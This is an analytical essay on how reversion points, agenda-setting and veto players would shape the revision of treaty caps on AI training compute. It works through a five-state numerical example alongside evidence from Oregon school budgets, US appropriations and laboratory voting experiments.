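# Reversion points and veto players in treaty default rules for AI thresholds

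## The threshold, the vote and what happens when it fails

A default, which political scientists call a reversion point, is the rule or value that applies when a vote on a change fails. Legislatures need one for years when they cannot pass a budget, and treaties need one for every limit their parties mean to revise. If the parties to a fishing treaty cannot agree on next year's catch, either last year's quota carries over or there is no quota, and fleets behave very differently in the two cases.

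The same problem would arise for artificial intelligence. Several groups have drafted treaties under which states would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. No treaty now in force sets such a limit, but anyone who writes one must expect the parties to revisit it and sometimes disagree. Two models from political science apply to these disagreements. In the late 1970s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much someone making a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can gain from a bad fallback. George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, the individual or collective actors who must agree to any change, addresses how hard it is to change an existing rule.

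### What a compute cap counts

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of small arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total over a training run is the model's training compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues treat this total as a proxy for what the model may be able to do. Some proposals also cap FLOP per second (FLOP/s or, confusingly, FLOPS), which measures how fast a chip or cluster works.

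*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of AI models, calculates the total number of operations in a run as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that peak which the run achieved. The larger Thomson model took about 88,000 hours of chip time. At full speed the chips would have performed 7.1 × 10²³ operations, but they averaged roughly 65% of full speed, which gives 4.6 × 10²³. Most of the uncertainty is in U, since assuming 30% throughout would have cut the total by more than half.

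A treaty would also have to specify which operations count toward the threshold. The most detailed draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which developers adjust a model that already works. It also converts operations at different numerical precisions to a common unit.

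Compute caps are set in powers of ten because the amounts involved differ by large multiples. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposed caps also vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that name a total above which training would be illegal: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

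On a one-metre ruler running from zero to 10²⁸, 10²⁷ would sit at ten centimetres, 10²⁶ at one centimetre and 10²⁴ at a tenth of a millimetre, so the differences between the strictest proposals would be hard to see. A logarithmic scale places the same caps at 24, 25, 26 and 27, and each step means ten times as much compute. On that scale, fivefold annual growth is 0.7 of a step a year. An error of a factor of about two, like the one over the chips' working speed in the Thomson calculation, is a third of a step.

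Public debate already uses these units. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a safety cutoff of 10²⁵ is about 100 times lower than the leading models' roughly 10²⁷, a gap of two steps on the log scale.

### Why the parties would have to revise the number

A fixed cap soon becomes too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as developers find better algorithms. If the parties chose 10²⁶ operations to stop models beyond a certain capability, then after two years a run about nine times smaller would produce an equally capable model, and the cap would have to fall to roughly 10²⁵ to have the same effect. The decline may also be uneven. The transformer, the network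 design behind current language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

As training runs grow, however, a threshold that covers a handful of models when governments set it covers many more a few years later, and developers then ask for a higher one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and to review it periodically. EU law permits updates but contains no formula for them.

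Pressure to loosen the threshold and pressure to tighten it both appeared within a few days in late 2026. Sacks made his objection on 30 November. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his warning that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a California bill, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish also said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders assume, which is a problem for a compute cap at any level.

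Treaty drafters commonly keep the obligations in the main text and put details that will go out of date in an annex, often with its own amendment procedure, so that the parties can revise a list or a number without renegotiating the whole treaty. Environmental treaties do this with protected species and banned chemicals. Scher and colleagues expect that numbers like theirs would plausibly end up outside the main agreement, as the details of nuclear inspections did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though they include them in their draft to make it concrete. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. That would help with the technical side, but disagreement could still block a revision, because the states would still vote if the panel only advises, and the panel's own members could deadlock if it decides.

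### Three rules that people run together

Who can block a change to a treaty, and what blocking achieves, depends on three provisions: the proposal rule (who may propose a change), the decision rule (how many must agree), and the default (what applies if they don't). In Scher and colleagues' draft, for instance, a technical body proposes changes, a council that begins with only the United States and China must approve them by consensus, and the old text stands if it doesn't.

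The proposal rule covers the order of voting as well as the right to propose, and the order alone can reverse a result. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, give a case with two states that must both agree. One wants a strict new rule and the other a mild one, but both prefer either rule to the existing situation. If they vote on the strict rule first, the state that wants the mild one can refuse, because it knows that the other will accept the mild rule afterwards. If they vote on the mild rule first, the state that wants the strict one can refuse for the same reason, and the strict rule passes. A setter, meaning a state or body that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, has even more power.

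Decision rules vary less in practice than on paper. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes, where unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules actually used. Qualified majorities, such as the two-thirds needed to amend the main species lists of the wildlife trade convention CITES, account for 22% of the formal rules and 8% of those used. Delegates under a four-fifths rule in an AI treaty might therefore seek consensus instead of voting, though presumably every delegate would know how a vote would come out.

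Whether unanimity favours the party that wants the least depends on what happens if the vote fails. The standard argument that it does is the political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", by which joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Hovi and Sprinz's main objection is that the law assumes a particular default. Underdal had in mind states negotiating a rule where none exists, so that failure leaves each of them free to act alone, but many votes take place under a rule that already exists.

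When the vote fails, there are two basic defaults. Under "reversion rule I" the existing joint rule continues, and under "reversion rule II" each state decides for itself. A cap that lapses unless the parties renew it has the effect of rule II, because the joint limit ends on the expiry date. A treaty could also name a fallback number in advance, or let a proposal take effect unless enough states object, but most of the argument about defaults starts from rules I and II.

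The European Union's 1996–97 treaty conference shows how the continuing rule works. A group of governments led by the United Kingdom wanted to limit member states' liability for breaking EU law. They came nowhere near unanimous support, so the European Court kept its existing powers. The unanimity requirement defeated the least enthusiastic governments here because the status quo already involved more cooperation than they wanted.

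The drawbacks of continuation grow with time. Fritz Scharpf, whose work on German federalism Hovi and Sprinz draw on, pointed out that a policy that suited everyone at adoption can become a poor one as circumstances change, yet under unanimity it survives as long as one member still prefers it. A compute cap would become outdated faster than most policies. On the threefold-a-year estimate, a cap that stays at 10²⁶ through two years of failed votes would weaken considerably, because it would end up permitting models that would have needed nearly ten times as much compute at the start.

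### Five states and one cap

An invented example illustrates these effects. Five hypothetical states, A to E, are parties to a treaty that prohibits training runs above a cap. Caps are written as exponents, so 26 means 10^26 FLOP. Each state has an ideal point, which is the cap it would choose if it could decide alone. The ideal points are 24 for A, 25 for B, 26 for C, 27 for D and 28 for E. The current cap is 26, and changing it takes four of the five votes, so any two states can block a proposal.

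The range is plausible. A's cap matches the strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and it would rule out a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. E's cap is ten times the loosest of those proposals and about twenty times the largest run that Epoch AI lists, so a state with that ideal point comes close to wanting no cap.

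Each state's loss equals the distance between its ideal point and the cap that applies. At a cap of 26, C loses nothing, B and D lose 1, and A and E lose 2. Every state has one vote and knows what the others want. A state votes for a proposal if its loss would be less than or equal to its loss under the default. If the default is 26 and someone proposes 25, A and B vote for it and C, D and E vote against it.

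Several of these assumptions are doubtful as descriptions of real governments. The model treats a cap one step too loose as equally harmful to a state as a cap one step too tight. Scher and colleagues would reject that, because they think an overly loose threshold risks catastrophe while an overly tight one only forgoes benefits. A real state A would probably lose much more from a loose cap. The model also assumes that every state obeys the cap, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden computing facilities to become much harder to detect as the threshold falls. Finally, states in the model vote only on their own loss from the cap, with no payments, threats or withdrawals. But Hovi and Sprinz recount how the United Kingdom, the least willing party to an EU directive on power-station pollution in the 1980s, eventually made concessions after other governments had compensated its allies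 and left it isolated.

To put a lapse on the same scale, we must also assume that every state cares only about the largest run anyone may carry out, because a dangerous model could do harm well beyond the country that built it. If the joint cap disappears, each state applies its own limit, and E's is the loosest. A lapse is then equivalent to a cap of 28.

| State | Ideal point | Loss if the cap stays at 26 | Loss if the cap lapses (28) |
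|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 28 | 2 | 0 |

This example replaces the four-fifths rule with unanimity and varies only the default. If the old cap of 26 stays in place after a failed vote, C can block any change with a single no vote, and it has reason to, because 26 is exactly the cap it wants. E can vote no as often as it likes, but the cap stays at 26, two steps tighter than E would choose.

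If the cap lapses unless all five renew it, C's veto gives it very little leverage, because using it would bring about a result that C dislikes. A, B and C vote to renew at 26. D loses 1 either way and also votes yes. E loses 2 under the renewed cap and nothing without it, so it votes no, as it would for any cap below 28. That one vote ends the joint limit and leaves A, B and C each two powers of ten further from the cap they wanted than renewal would have.

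## How a fallback strengthens the state that makes the proposal

A state that likes the fallback needs only its own vote to get it, as when E let the cap lapse. A state that dislikes the fallback can also benefit from it if that state alone writes the proposal and the states whose votes it needs want to avoid the fallback too. The Romer–Rosenthal model gives the size of that benefit.

### The setter, the pivot and the default

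*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) starts from American school budgets. In many districts, officials propose a budget, residents vote yes or no, and state law fixes what the district may spend if they vote no. Economists usually assumed that majority voting would produce the budget preferred by the median voter, who has as many voters wanting to spend more as wanting to spend less, because rival proposals would converge on it. A school referendum has no rival proposals, so residents who want a smaller budget can choose only between the proposal and the fallback.

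The model uses three positions on a line, which can represent a cap in powers of ten as well as a budget. Let s be the setter's ideal point, q the default, and p the ideal point of the pivot, the last voter whose support the setter needs. Everyone knows all three. The setter makes one proposal, x. If enough voters accept it, x applies, and otherwise q does.

The pivot votes yes if the proposal x is at least as close to its ideal point p as the default q is. Suppose the default is tighter than the pivot would like, so that q < p. The pivot then accepts anything from q up to 2p − q, which is as far above p as q is below it. The setter proposes the point in that range closest to its own ideal point, s. If s lies inside the range, the setter gets exactly what it wants. If s is looser than 2p − q, the setter proposes 2p − q, and the pivot ends up no better off than under the default.

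If the default q is already looser than the pivot wants and the setter wants it looser still, the pivot will reject every proposal the setter prefers to q, so q stays in place.

A setter may also be content with the default, in which case it does best to propose nothing. Political scientists call this gatekeeping. Suppose the five states' cap has lapsed, which is equivalent to a cap of 28, and only E may propose a new one. A, B, C and D would all vote for 27, and four votes would pass it. But E wants 28, so it proposes nothing and the other four never get to vote.

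### E proposes, and the cap tightens by itself

A treaty might well contain a default that E dislikes. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as estimated, a cap has to fall by about half a step a year to keep its effect. Cautious drafters could write that schedule into the treaty, to apply unless the parties agree on something else. It would lower the cap from 26 to 24 in about four years.

E now has the sole right to propose a cap, and the states vote on it once, without amendments. E needs the support of three other states. D is the easiest to win over to a looser cap, then C, then B, so B (p = 25) is the pivot. When the default q is 25 or tighter, the loosest cap B accepts is 50 − q.

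| Default if the vote fails | B's loss under the default | Loosest cap B accepts | Result when E proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (no tightening) | 1 | 26 | 26, no proposal |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 25, no proposal |
| 24 | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| 23 | 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 22 | 3 | 28 | 28 |

Tightening the default slightly hurts E, because at a default of 25 B already has the cap it wants and will reject any change. Each further step of tightening in the default loosens the resulting cap by one step, until the cap reaches E's ideal point at 28. A votes no each time and loses. The drafters wanted protection against a loose cap, but a default of 22 would give them the loosest cap any party wants.

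B compares E's proposal with what happens if it says no, and its own ideal point is not on offer. The worse the outcome of a no is for B, the worse a proposal it will accept. E would lose 6 under a cap of 22, twice as much as B, but in this version of the model that does not weaken E, because E has already made its one proposal and the choice is now B's.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without voter approval than if every tax needs it, a result they called seemingly perverse. If every tax needs approval, rejecting a proposal means having no schools, and officials can use that prospect to pass a large budget. They applied the same reasoning to a 1976 bill in Congress that would have made federal programmes expire unless Congress renewed them every five years. They expected the bill to strengthen agencies whose programmes a majority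 did not want to lose, as long as those agencies controlled the proposals, whereas the bill's critics mostly worried about the workload.

The exchange is exactly one-for-one only if B minds a cap that is too loose as much as one that is equally too tight. If B minded a step too loose twice as much as a step too tight, E could get only 25.5, 26 and 26.5 from defaults of 24, 23 and 22. A tighter default would still get E a looser cap, because Romer and Rosenthal's proofs require only that each voter has a single favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. With lopsided preferences, the pivotal voter can also change with the default. In their example of three voters deciding how much to spend on replacing a bridge, the pivotal voter changes four times as the old bridge improves.

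The voting rule also matters. If a proposal needed only three of the five votes, C would be the pivot, and a default of 24 would be enough for E to get its 28. Under unanimity, A would be the pivot, and even a default of 22 would get E no more than 26. In the one-vote model, requiring more votes protects the states that want a tight threshold from a proposer that wants a loose one.

### School budgets in Oregon

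Oregon offered an unusually clean test because fallbacks varied widely between districts and present-day officials could not influence them. The state computed each district's fallback from a base figure related to its spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year, so districts that had spent little in 1916 faced a fallback close to zero.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 of these districts as they set budgets for 1971–72. Proposals averaged $957 per student. The statistical model included a cutoff, estimated from the data at $211 per student, below which a district could not keep its schools open. Districts just below the cutoff proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, holding income, tax price and family size constant. Some Oregon districts did close their schools for several months after voters failed to pass a budget.

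Other results fit the simple model less well. With full information, a setter would ask for exactly as much as the pivot will accept, so every proposal would pass narrowly. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and four needed four. Above the cutoff, proposals rose somewhat with the fallback, whereas they fall in the full-information model. Ladha and colleagues attribute the failed votes to setters who misjudge turnout or opinion.

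The voters also had bad information. State aid averaged $229 per student and would have arrived whatever the result of the vote, but the estimates suggest that voters behaved as if it did not exist. They therefore believed their fallback was worse than it was, which benefited officials. In a treaty, E's leverage would likewise depend on what B believes will happen after a failed vote, and a vague default leaves E room to exaggerate how bad that outcome would be.

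Comparisons between districts are uncertain because those with a low fallback may also differ in other ways. A later change in the law helps with this problem. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed every district a fallback of at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

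The setter's behaviour also seems to depend on the size of the electorate. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 New York districts for 1975–76 and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small ones came closer to what the median voter wanted. If this is because officials in small districts have to live with the people they take advantage of, a treaty conference of a few dozen governments that meet every year may behave more like a small district.

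### Appropriations and the threat of zero

Annual funding for US federal agencies works similarly. Congress writes the bill, and the president can accept or veto it. If no bill passes before the new fiscal year, funding legally falls to zero, but Congress routinely passes a stopgap at last year's rate or the rate in the pending bill, whichever is lower.

Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, pointed out that when the fallback is low, a president who wants to spend less than Congress can threaten a veto, since the stopgap might suit him better than the bill. A president who wants to spend more cannot, because a veto would bring him even less. They tested this on 1,230 observations of 43 agencies and programmes from fiscal 1948 to 1979 by estimating how closely the final appropriation followed the president's request. The coefficient was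 1.01 when the president asked for no more than Congress gave, so that a request 1% higher went with an appropriation about 1% higher. It was 0.46 when he asked for more. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, none of them for spending too little.

One weakness of the test is that Kiewiet and McCubbins sorted cases by comparing the request with the appropriation, and the appropriation is also what they were trying to explain. They corrected for this statistically, but their substitute for the request correlated only about 0.4 with the actual request. The coefficient of 0.46 is also well above zero, whereas under the strict model the veto gives no influence to a president who wants a larger appropriation. Presidents also have other means of persuasion, such as public opinion and favours.

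Kiewiet and McCubbins's explanation of the stopgap matters more for treaty design than their coefficients do. The House Appropriations Committee could in principle extract whatever it liked by threatening to leave agencies with the legal default of zero funding. Kiewiet and McCubbins argued that the committee would be bluffing, because its own members would not want to shut the agencies down, and that the rest of Congress would punish it if the threat were ever serious. They saw the stopgap rule as insurance for members against extortion by their own committee.

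The five states could protect themselves in the same way. Suppose the default is 22, E has proposed 28, and B is deciding whether to refuse. If a state other than E can propose a stopgap at the old cap of 26, all five will vote for it (A loses 2 under either 22 or 26, and the other four prefer 26). B then expects 26 if the vote on 28 fails, so it refuses 28, and E gains nothing from the harsh default. A harsh default therefore helps the proposing state only while no other state can replace that default at the last minute.

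### What setters do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments remove most of the uncertainty about what people want, because the experimenter decides what each outcome pays. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) used such experiments to test whether a monopoly on proposals lets its holder impose its favourite among the outcomes that can beat the status quo. They concluded that the holder can bargain over the outcome but cannot impose it.

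*Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2005) describes the Romer–Rosenthal game, in which one committee member makes a single proposal, the committee chooses between it and the status quo by majority vote, and the session ends. Eavey and Miller ran the game with a short list of options and also with positions along a line. In both versions, proposers gave the other members more than they had to. In a related experiment, they had tested a fair outcome against the one that theory predicts when a single member controls the proposals, and groups chose the fair outcome in eight of ten trials.

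Palfrey compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In theory the proposer should keep nearly everything, but the most common offer is an even split, and the average is about 60–40. Similarly, in experiments on legislative bargaining, proposers do better than the others but not as well as theory predicts, and some proposals fail.

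Setters may be generous because they care about fairness or because they expect others to reject an insulting offer, and the results above do not separate the two motives. Fear of rejection would probably be enough to make E generous. A proposal of 28 against a default of 22 leaves B exactly indifferent, so a little resentment in B's capital would lead B to reject it, leaving E with a cap of 22. If E proposes 27 instead, B is a full step better off than under the default, and E gives up only one step. Governments differ from students dividing small sums, but they also have a reason to reject insulting offers, because their voters dislike seeing them bullied.

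### When the setter is unsure of the pivot

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) acknowledged that the basic model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The model's most obviously unrealistic assumption is that the setter knows what everyone wants.

Suppose B's ideal point is 25, as before, but E thinks it may be 24.5. With a default of 23, a B at 25 accepts anything up to 27, while a B at 24.5 accepts nothing above 26. A proposal of 26 passes either way and leaves E with a loss of 2. A proposal of 27 leaves E with a loss of 1 if it passes, but if it fails the cap falls to 23 and E loses 5. If E minimises its average loss, it should propose 27 only when it is at least 75% sure that B is at 25.

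A harsher default also makes a failed vote worse for E, so E takes fewer risks. With a default of 24, E needs to be only 50% sure before asking for the looser cap, but with a default of 22 it needs to be 83% sure. Its safe proposal still loosens, from 25 to 26 to 27, as the default tightens from 24 to 22. Uncertainty takes away some of E's gain, but harsher defaults still lead to looser results.

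Uncertainty about what B will accept also explains why votes fail. With full information, E would never propose anything that B rejects. The Oregon defeats are consistent with setters who sometimes overestimate what voters will accept. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per student cut the first-round yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

### Asking again after a defeat

Few treaty conferences end for good after one vote. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979), the setter may hold several elections in a row and does not know who will turn out. If voters treat each election as the last, the setter's best plan is to start with a high request and lower it a little each time, hoping that a favorable turnout will approve one of the larger early requests.

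Few Oregon officials cut their budget requests by much after losing a vote. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 put the same proposal up again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut the request by more than 2%. The estimated effect of the first result on the second proposal was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet all 42 districts eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggested that turnout rises as school closure approaches, especially among people with the most to lose. They cited a Michigan district where a budget lost, then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children came to vote. Some residents may also have changed their minds as closure became more likely. If these explanations are right, the fallback did more to pass the later budgets than any concession from the officials.

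A setter may gain nothing from a second proposal if voters look ahead. Suppose the default is again 23, E is unsure whether B is at 25 or 24.5, and E can propose again if its first proposal loses. E could then ask for 27 first and fall back on 26. If E is less than 75% sure that B is at 25, it would ask for 26 on the last vote. A B at 25 expects this and would lose 2 under 27 but only 1 under 26, so it votes down 27 and waits. E gets 26, as it would have with a single vote. If E is more than 75% sure, a B at 25 may still vote down 27 the first time, but a B at 24.5 would have done the same, so E learns nothing from the defeat. E asks for 27 again, and a B at 25 accepts on the last vote because it loses 2 either way. E again does no better than with a single vote. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar conjecture about a monopolist selling a durable good, who has to compete with the lower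 prices that buyers expect it to charge later.

Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, showed that the parallel can fail when people bargain over a policy. A buyer always prefers a lower price, but a voter can find a later offer too close to the default. If E's next offer would be 24.5, for instance, a B at 25 would lose half a step by waiting, and so would accept a first offer as loose as 25.5. In such cases, being able to revise a proposal helps the setter. Evdokimov also found conditions under which requiring more votes helps the setter, which reverses the result of the one-vote model. The larger majority forces any revised offer closer to the default, and a voter who dislikes that prospect will accept a first offer further from the default. He suggested that American states which require 60% approval for school budgets may therefore have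 larger budgets than those which require half, but he did not test this prediction.

A drafter cannot determine from theory alone whether a second vote would weaken E, because models with longer sequences of proposals support different answers. In one equilibrium of *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), the proposer lowers its proposal after each rejection, much as in the 1979 model. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) describes equilibria in which the proposer keeps a high payoff by "leapfrogging", which means settling early with the types of opponent who would concede least. This makes it credible to hold out for more from the rest.

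### Amendments and the order of voting

These results assume that the other states cannot amend E's proposal. Suppose instead that any state can move an amendment to the proposed cap and a simple majority can adopt it, while the final vote still requires four-fifths. If the default is 23 and E proposes 27, C moves to replace 27 with 26, and A, B and C vote for the change. No further amendment can win, because only A and B want a tighter number and only D and E want a looser one. The final vote is then between 26 and 23, and B, C, D and E choose 26. With a default of 22 and a proposal of 28, the result is again 26, so open amendments remove everything E gained from the harsher defaults.

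Experiments confirm that amendment rules affect outcomes. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (1980), Kormendi and Plott put business students into committees of five that each had to pick a point on a plane. Students earned credit towards their grade by outperforming people in the same position on other committees, so they had no reason to harm members of their own. When anyone could amend, the chosen points lay on average 2.2 units from the one that majority rule predicts. Kormendi and Plott then gave sole control over amendments to one member, whose ideal point was about 130 units from the majority's. One committee still chose the majority's point, but most of the others moved roughly a third to two-thirds of the way towards that member's ideal point.

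Take-it-or-leave-it votes are nevertheless common in politics. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, list several, including the American "fast-track" procedure, under which Congress can approve or reject a treaty that the president has negotiated but cannot change it. Many parliamentary governments can turn a bill into a vote of confidence. In 1995 Italian deputies proposed more than 150 amendments to a budget, but the prime minister made the budget a question of confidence and it passed without them. Romer and Rosenthal also noted an advantage of take-it-or-leave-it votes, which is that they always produce a decision. When amendments are allowed and no option, including the status quo, beats all the others, a majority can keep replacing one option with another without settling on any.

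Whoever decides the order of voting has some of the setter's power, even with no amendments and no single setter. Hovi and Sprinz give a case in which reversing the order of two votes reverses the winner, and the same can happen among the five states. If the default is 23 and caps of 26 and 27 are both proposed, either cap would beat the default on its own.

- If the states vote on 27 first, A, B and C reject it, because they know that 26 will pass next. The result is 26.
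- If the states vote on 26 first, D and E reject it, because they know that 27 will pass next. Two votes are enough to block, and the result is 27.

The cap voted on last wins in both cases. This reasoning assumes that everyone looks one vote ahead and that neither side can commit to rejecting the other's cap no matter what happens. Hovi and Sprinz state the second assumption explicitly.

Real committees behave roughly like this, with complications. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), written by members of a flying club, came out of the club's vote on which aircraft to buy. It concluded that control of the agenda alone can, within limits not yet established, control a group's decision. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* studied laboratory committees that voted on a known series of proposals. Chairs ordered the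 proposals to suit themselves, but members also traded support in ways that favoured the early proposals. A model of purely self-interested voting on each item leaves out such trades.

### A setter with several proposals to make

A setter may also keep making proposals after one has passed. In an example from *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010), three players divide $10 by majority vote. The default gives them $3, $3 and $4 respectively, and the first player makes all the proposals. If there is only one vote, the first player proposes $7, $3 and $0, and the second player, who is no worse off, accepts.

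If the first player, who makes the proposals, can reopen the decision, it can propose to keep all ten dollars once the third player has nothing, and the third has no reason to object. The second player therefore refuses any division that leaves the third with nothing. The result is a split of four, three and three, so the first player ends up with three dollars less than if it could not reopen the decision.

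Dahm and Glazer reached the opposite conclusion for a setter who will later make another proposal on a separate matter. In their example, 100 legislators each lose $10,000 to a first proposal that benefits only the setter, yet nearly all vote for it. In the next round, a majority of 51 will each come out one dollar ahead while the other 49 lose another $10,000, and the setter will leave anyone who voted no out of that majority. Since a single no vote would not stop the first proposal, each legislator votes yes to protect their place. This works only if the setter can favour some voters over others. E cannot exclude B from a cap that binds all five states alike, but it could exclude B from money or access to chips.

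*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition under which repeated proposals make the setter all-powerful. The setter makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds, and whatever wins one round becomes the default in the next. With enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite outcome if every other outcome can be changed in some way that both the setter and enough voters would prefer. Ali and colleagues call such a situation manipulable.

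A vote on the cap alone is not manipulable. If the default is 24, E can move it to 26, but no looser cap can then win four votes, however many rounds remain. But Ali and colleagues show that problems with three or more independent issues are almost always manipulable, and that adding transfers makes any problem manipulable under a rule that gives no single voter a veto, such as four votes out of five. If E could combine the cap with payments in successive proposals, and everyone knew when the last vote would come, E would get its cap of 28 in the model whatever the default. Drafters who must give one party the sole right to propose would therefore have reason to keep the vote on the cap separate from everything else.

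## Which thresholds cannot be moved, and which states hold them in place

E gained nothing from its sole right to propose when the default was 25 or 26, because no looser cap could win four votes. How much a setter can gain therefore depends on how far the other parties would agree to move the default, and Tsebelis's theory gives a way to measure this.

### Veto players and the winset

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared governments by their capacity to change policy. He counted veto players, whereas political scientists had usually sorted governments into types, such as presidential or parliamentary, and two-party or multiparty. The veto players in the United States are the president, the House and the Senate. In a coalition government, they are the parties in the coalition.

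The winset of an existing rule is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to it. Tsebelis (2002) notes in *Veto Players* that "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact, but he refers to the status quo because the two usually coincide. They differ in a treaty whose limit lapses, so here "winset" always means the proposals that every veto player prefers to the default.

On a line of caps, a state with ideal point p accepts anything between the default q and 2p − q, and the winset is the range that all the veto players accept. Suppose the five states decide by unanimity and the default is 23. A accepts caps up to 25, B up to 27, and the others accept even higher caps, so the winset runs from 23 to 25. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot extend it. Greater distance between the players can't extend it either. If A's ideal point were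 23.5 instead of 24, A would accept nothing above 24, and the winset would shrink by half. When the default lies anywhere between the ideal points of A and E, the winset is empty, because A rejects every looser cap and E rejects every tighter one.

A state's veto makes no difference if its ideal point lies between those of two other states with vetoes. If A and E both prefer some cap to the default, their ideal points are on the same side of the midpoint between that cap and the default, and so are those of B, C and D, which lie between them. B, C and D will therefore agree to anything that A and E agree to. Tsebelis (2000) calls this absorption and proves it for any number of policy dimensions in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Counting vetoes can therefore mislead. If the five-state treaty required unanimity and admitted forty more members with ideal points between 24 and 28,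 it would be no harder to amend than before.

The theory predicts how far policy can move but not whether the result is good. Economists had argued that governments with many veto players run larger deficits because each player demands a share of the budget. Tsebelis replied that many veto players preserve a country's usual deficit, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

### The core under different voting rules

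A cap whose winset is empty belongs to the core, the set of thresholds that no proposal can defeat. Suppose n states with equal votes decide a single number, and a change needs k votes, with k more than half. If the states are ordered by ideal point, tightest first, the core runs from the (n − k + 1)th ideal point to the kth. A state opposes any loosening if its ideal point is at or below the current cap. When the cap is at or above the (n − k + 1)th ideal point, at least n − k + 1 states oppose loosening, so at most k − 1 support it and it fails. By the same reasoning from the other end, tightening fails when the cap is at or below the kth ideal point.

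With five states and four votes needed, the core runs from the second ideal point to the fourth, which is 25 to 27. Any two states can block a change, but the pivotal state is B for a looser cap, as before, and D for a tighter one. A and E have the most extreme ideal points but don't affect the core. If E's ideal point were 35, the core would still end at 27.

At the current cap of 26, A, B and C all oppose loosening, so the cap would hold even if C changed its mind. A cap of 25 would hold only if A and B both opposed loosening it, and a cap of 27 only if D and E both opposed tightening it. The states can change a cap outside the core. As E found, they could loosen a cap of 24 to no higher than 26, and by the same logic they could tighten a cap of 28 to no lower than 26.

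Under unanimity, the core is 24 to 28, the full range of the five ideal points. Under simple majority, it shrinks to 26, the median and C's ideal point.

Under a qualified majority, new members can make the cap easier to change rather than harder, because no single state has to agree and the veto player is the conference as a whole. If five more states joined, all wanting 26, and a change needed eight of ten votes, the core would run from the third ideal point to the eighth. Both would be 26, so the conference could move any other cap.

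Drafters also have to specify whose votes count. Tsebelis points out that a majority of all members is harder to reach than a majority of those voting, because under the first rule an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If a third of the members stay away, the proposal needs three-quarters of those present. A member that opposes everything on principle has a similar effect. If E voted against every change, including loosening, to show its contempt for the treaty, the other four would all have to agree. The core would then stretch from 24 to 27, and A, the state with which E has least in common, would gain a veto.

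### Council seats and weighted votes

Treaties often give some members more than an equal vote, for example through a council whose members must each consent in addition to the vote of the whole conference. A seat for C would change nothing, because the conference already absorbs C's veto. A seat for E would extend the core to 28. If the cap were 28, A, B, C and D would all vote to tighten it, but E could block the change alone.

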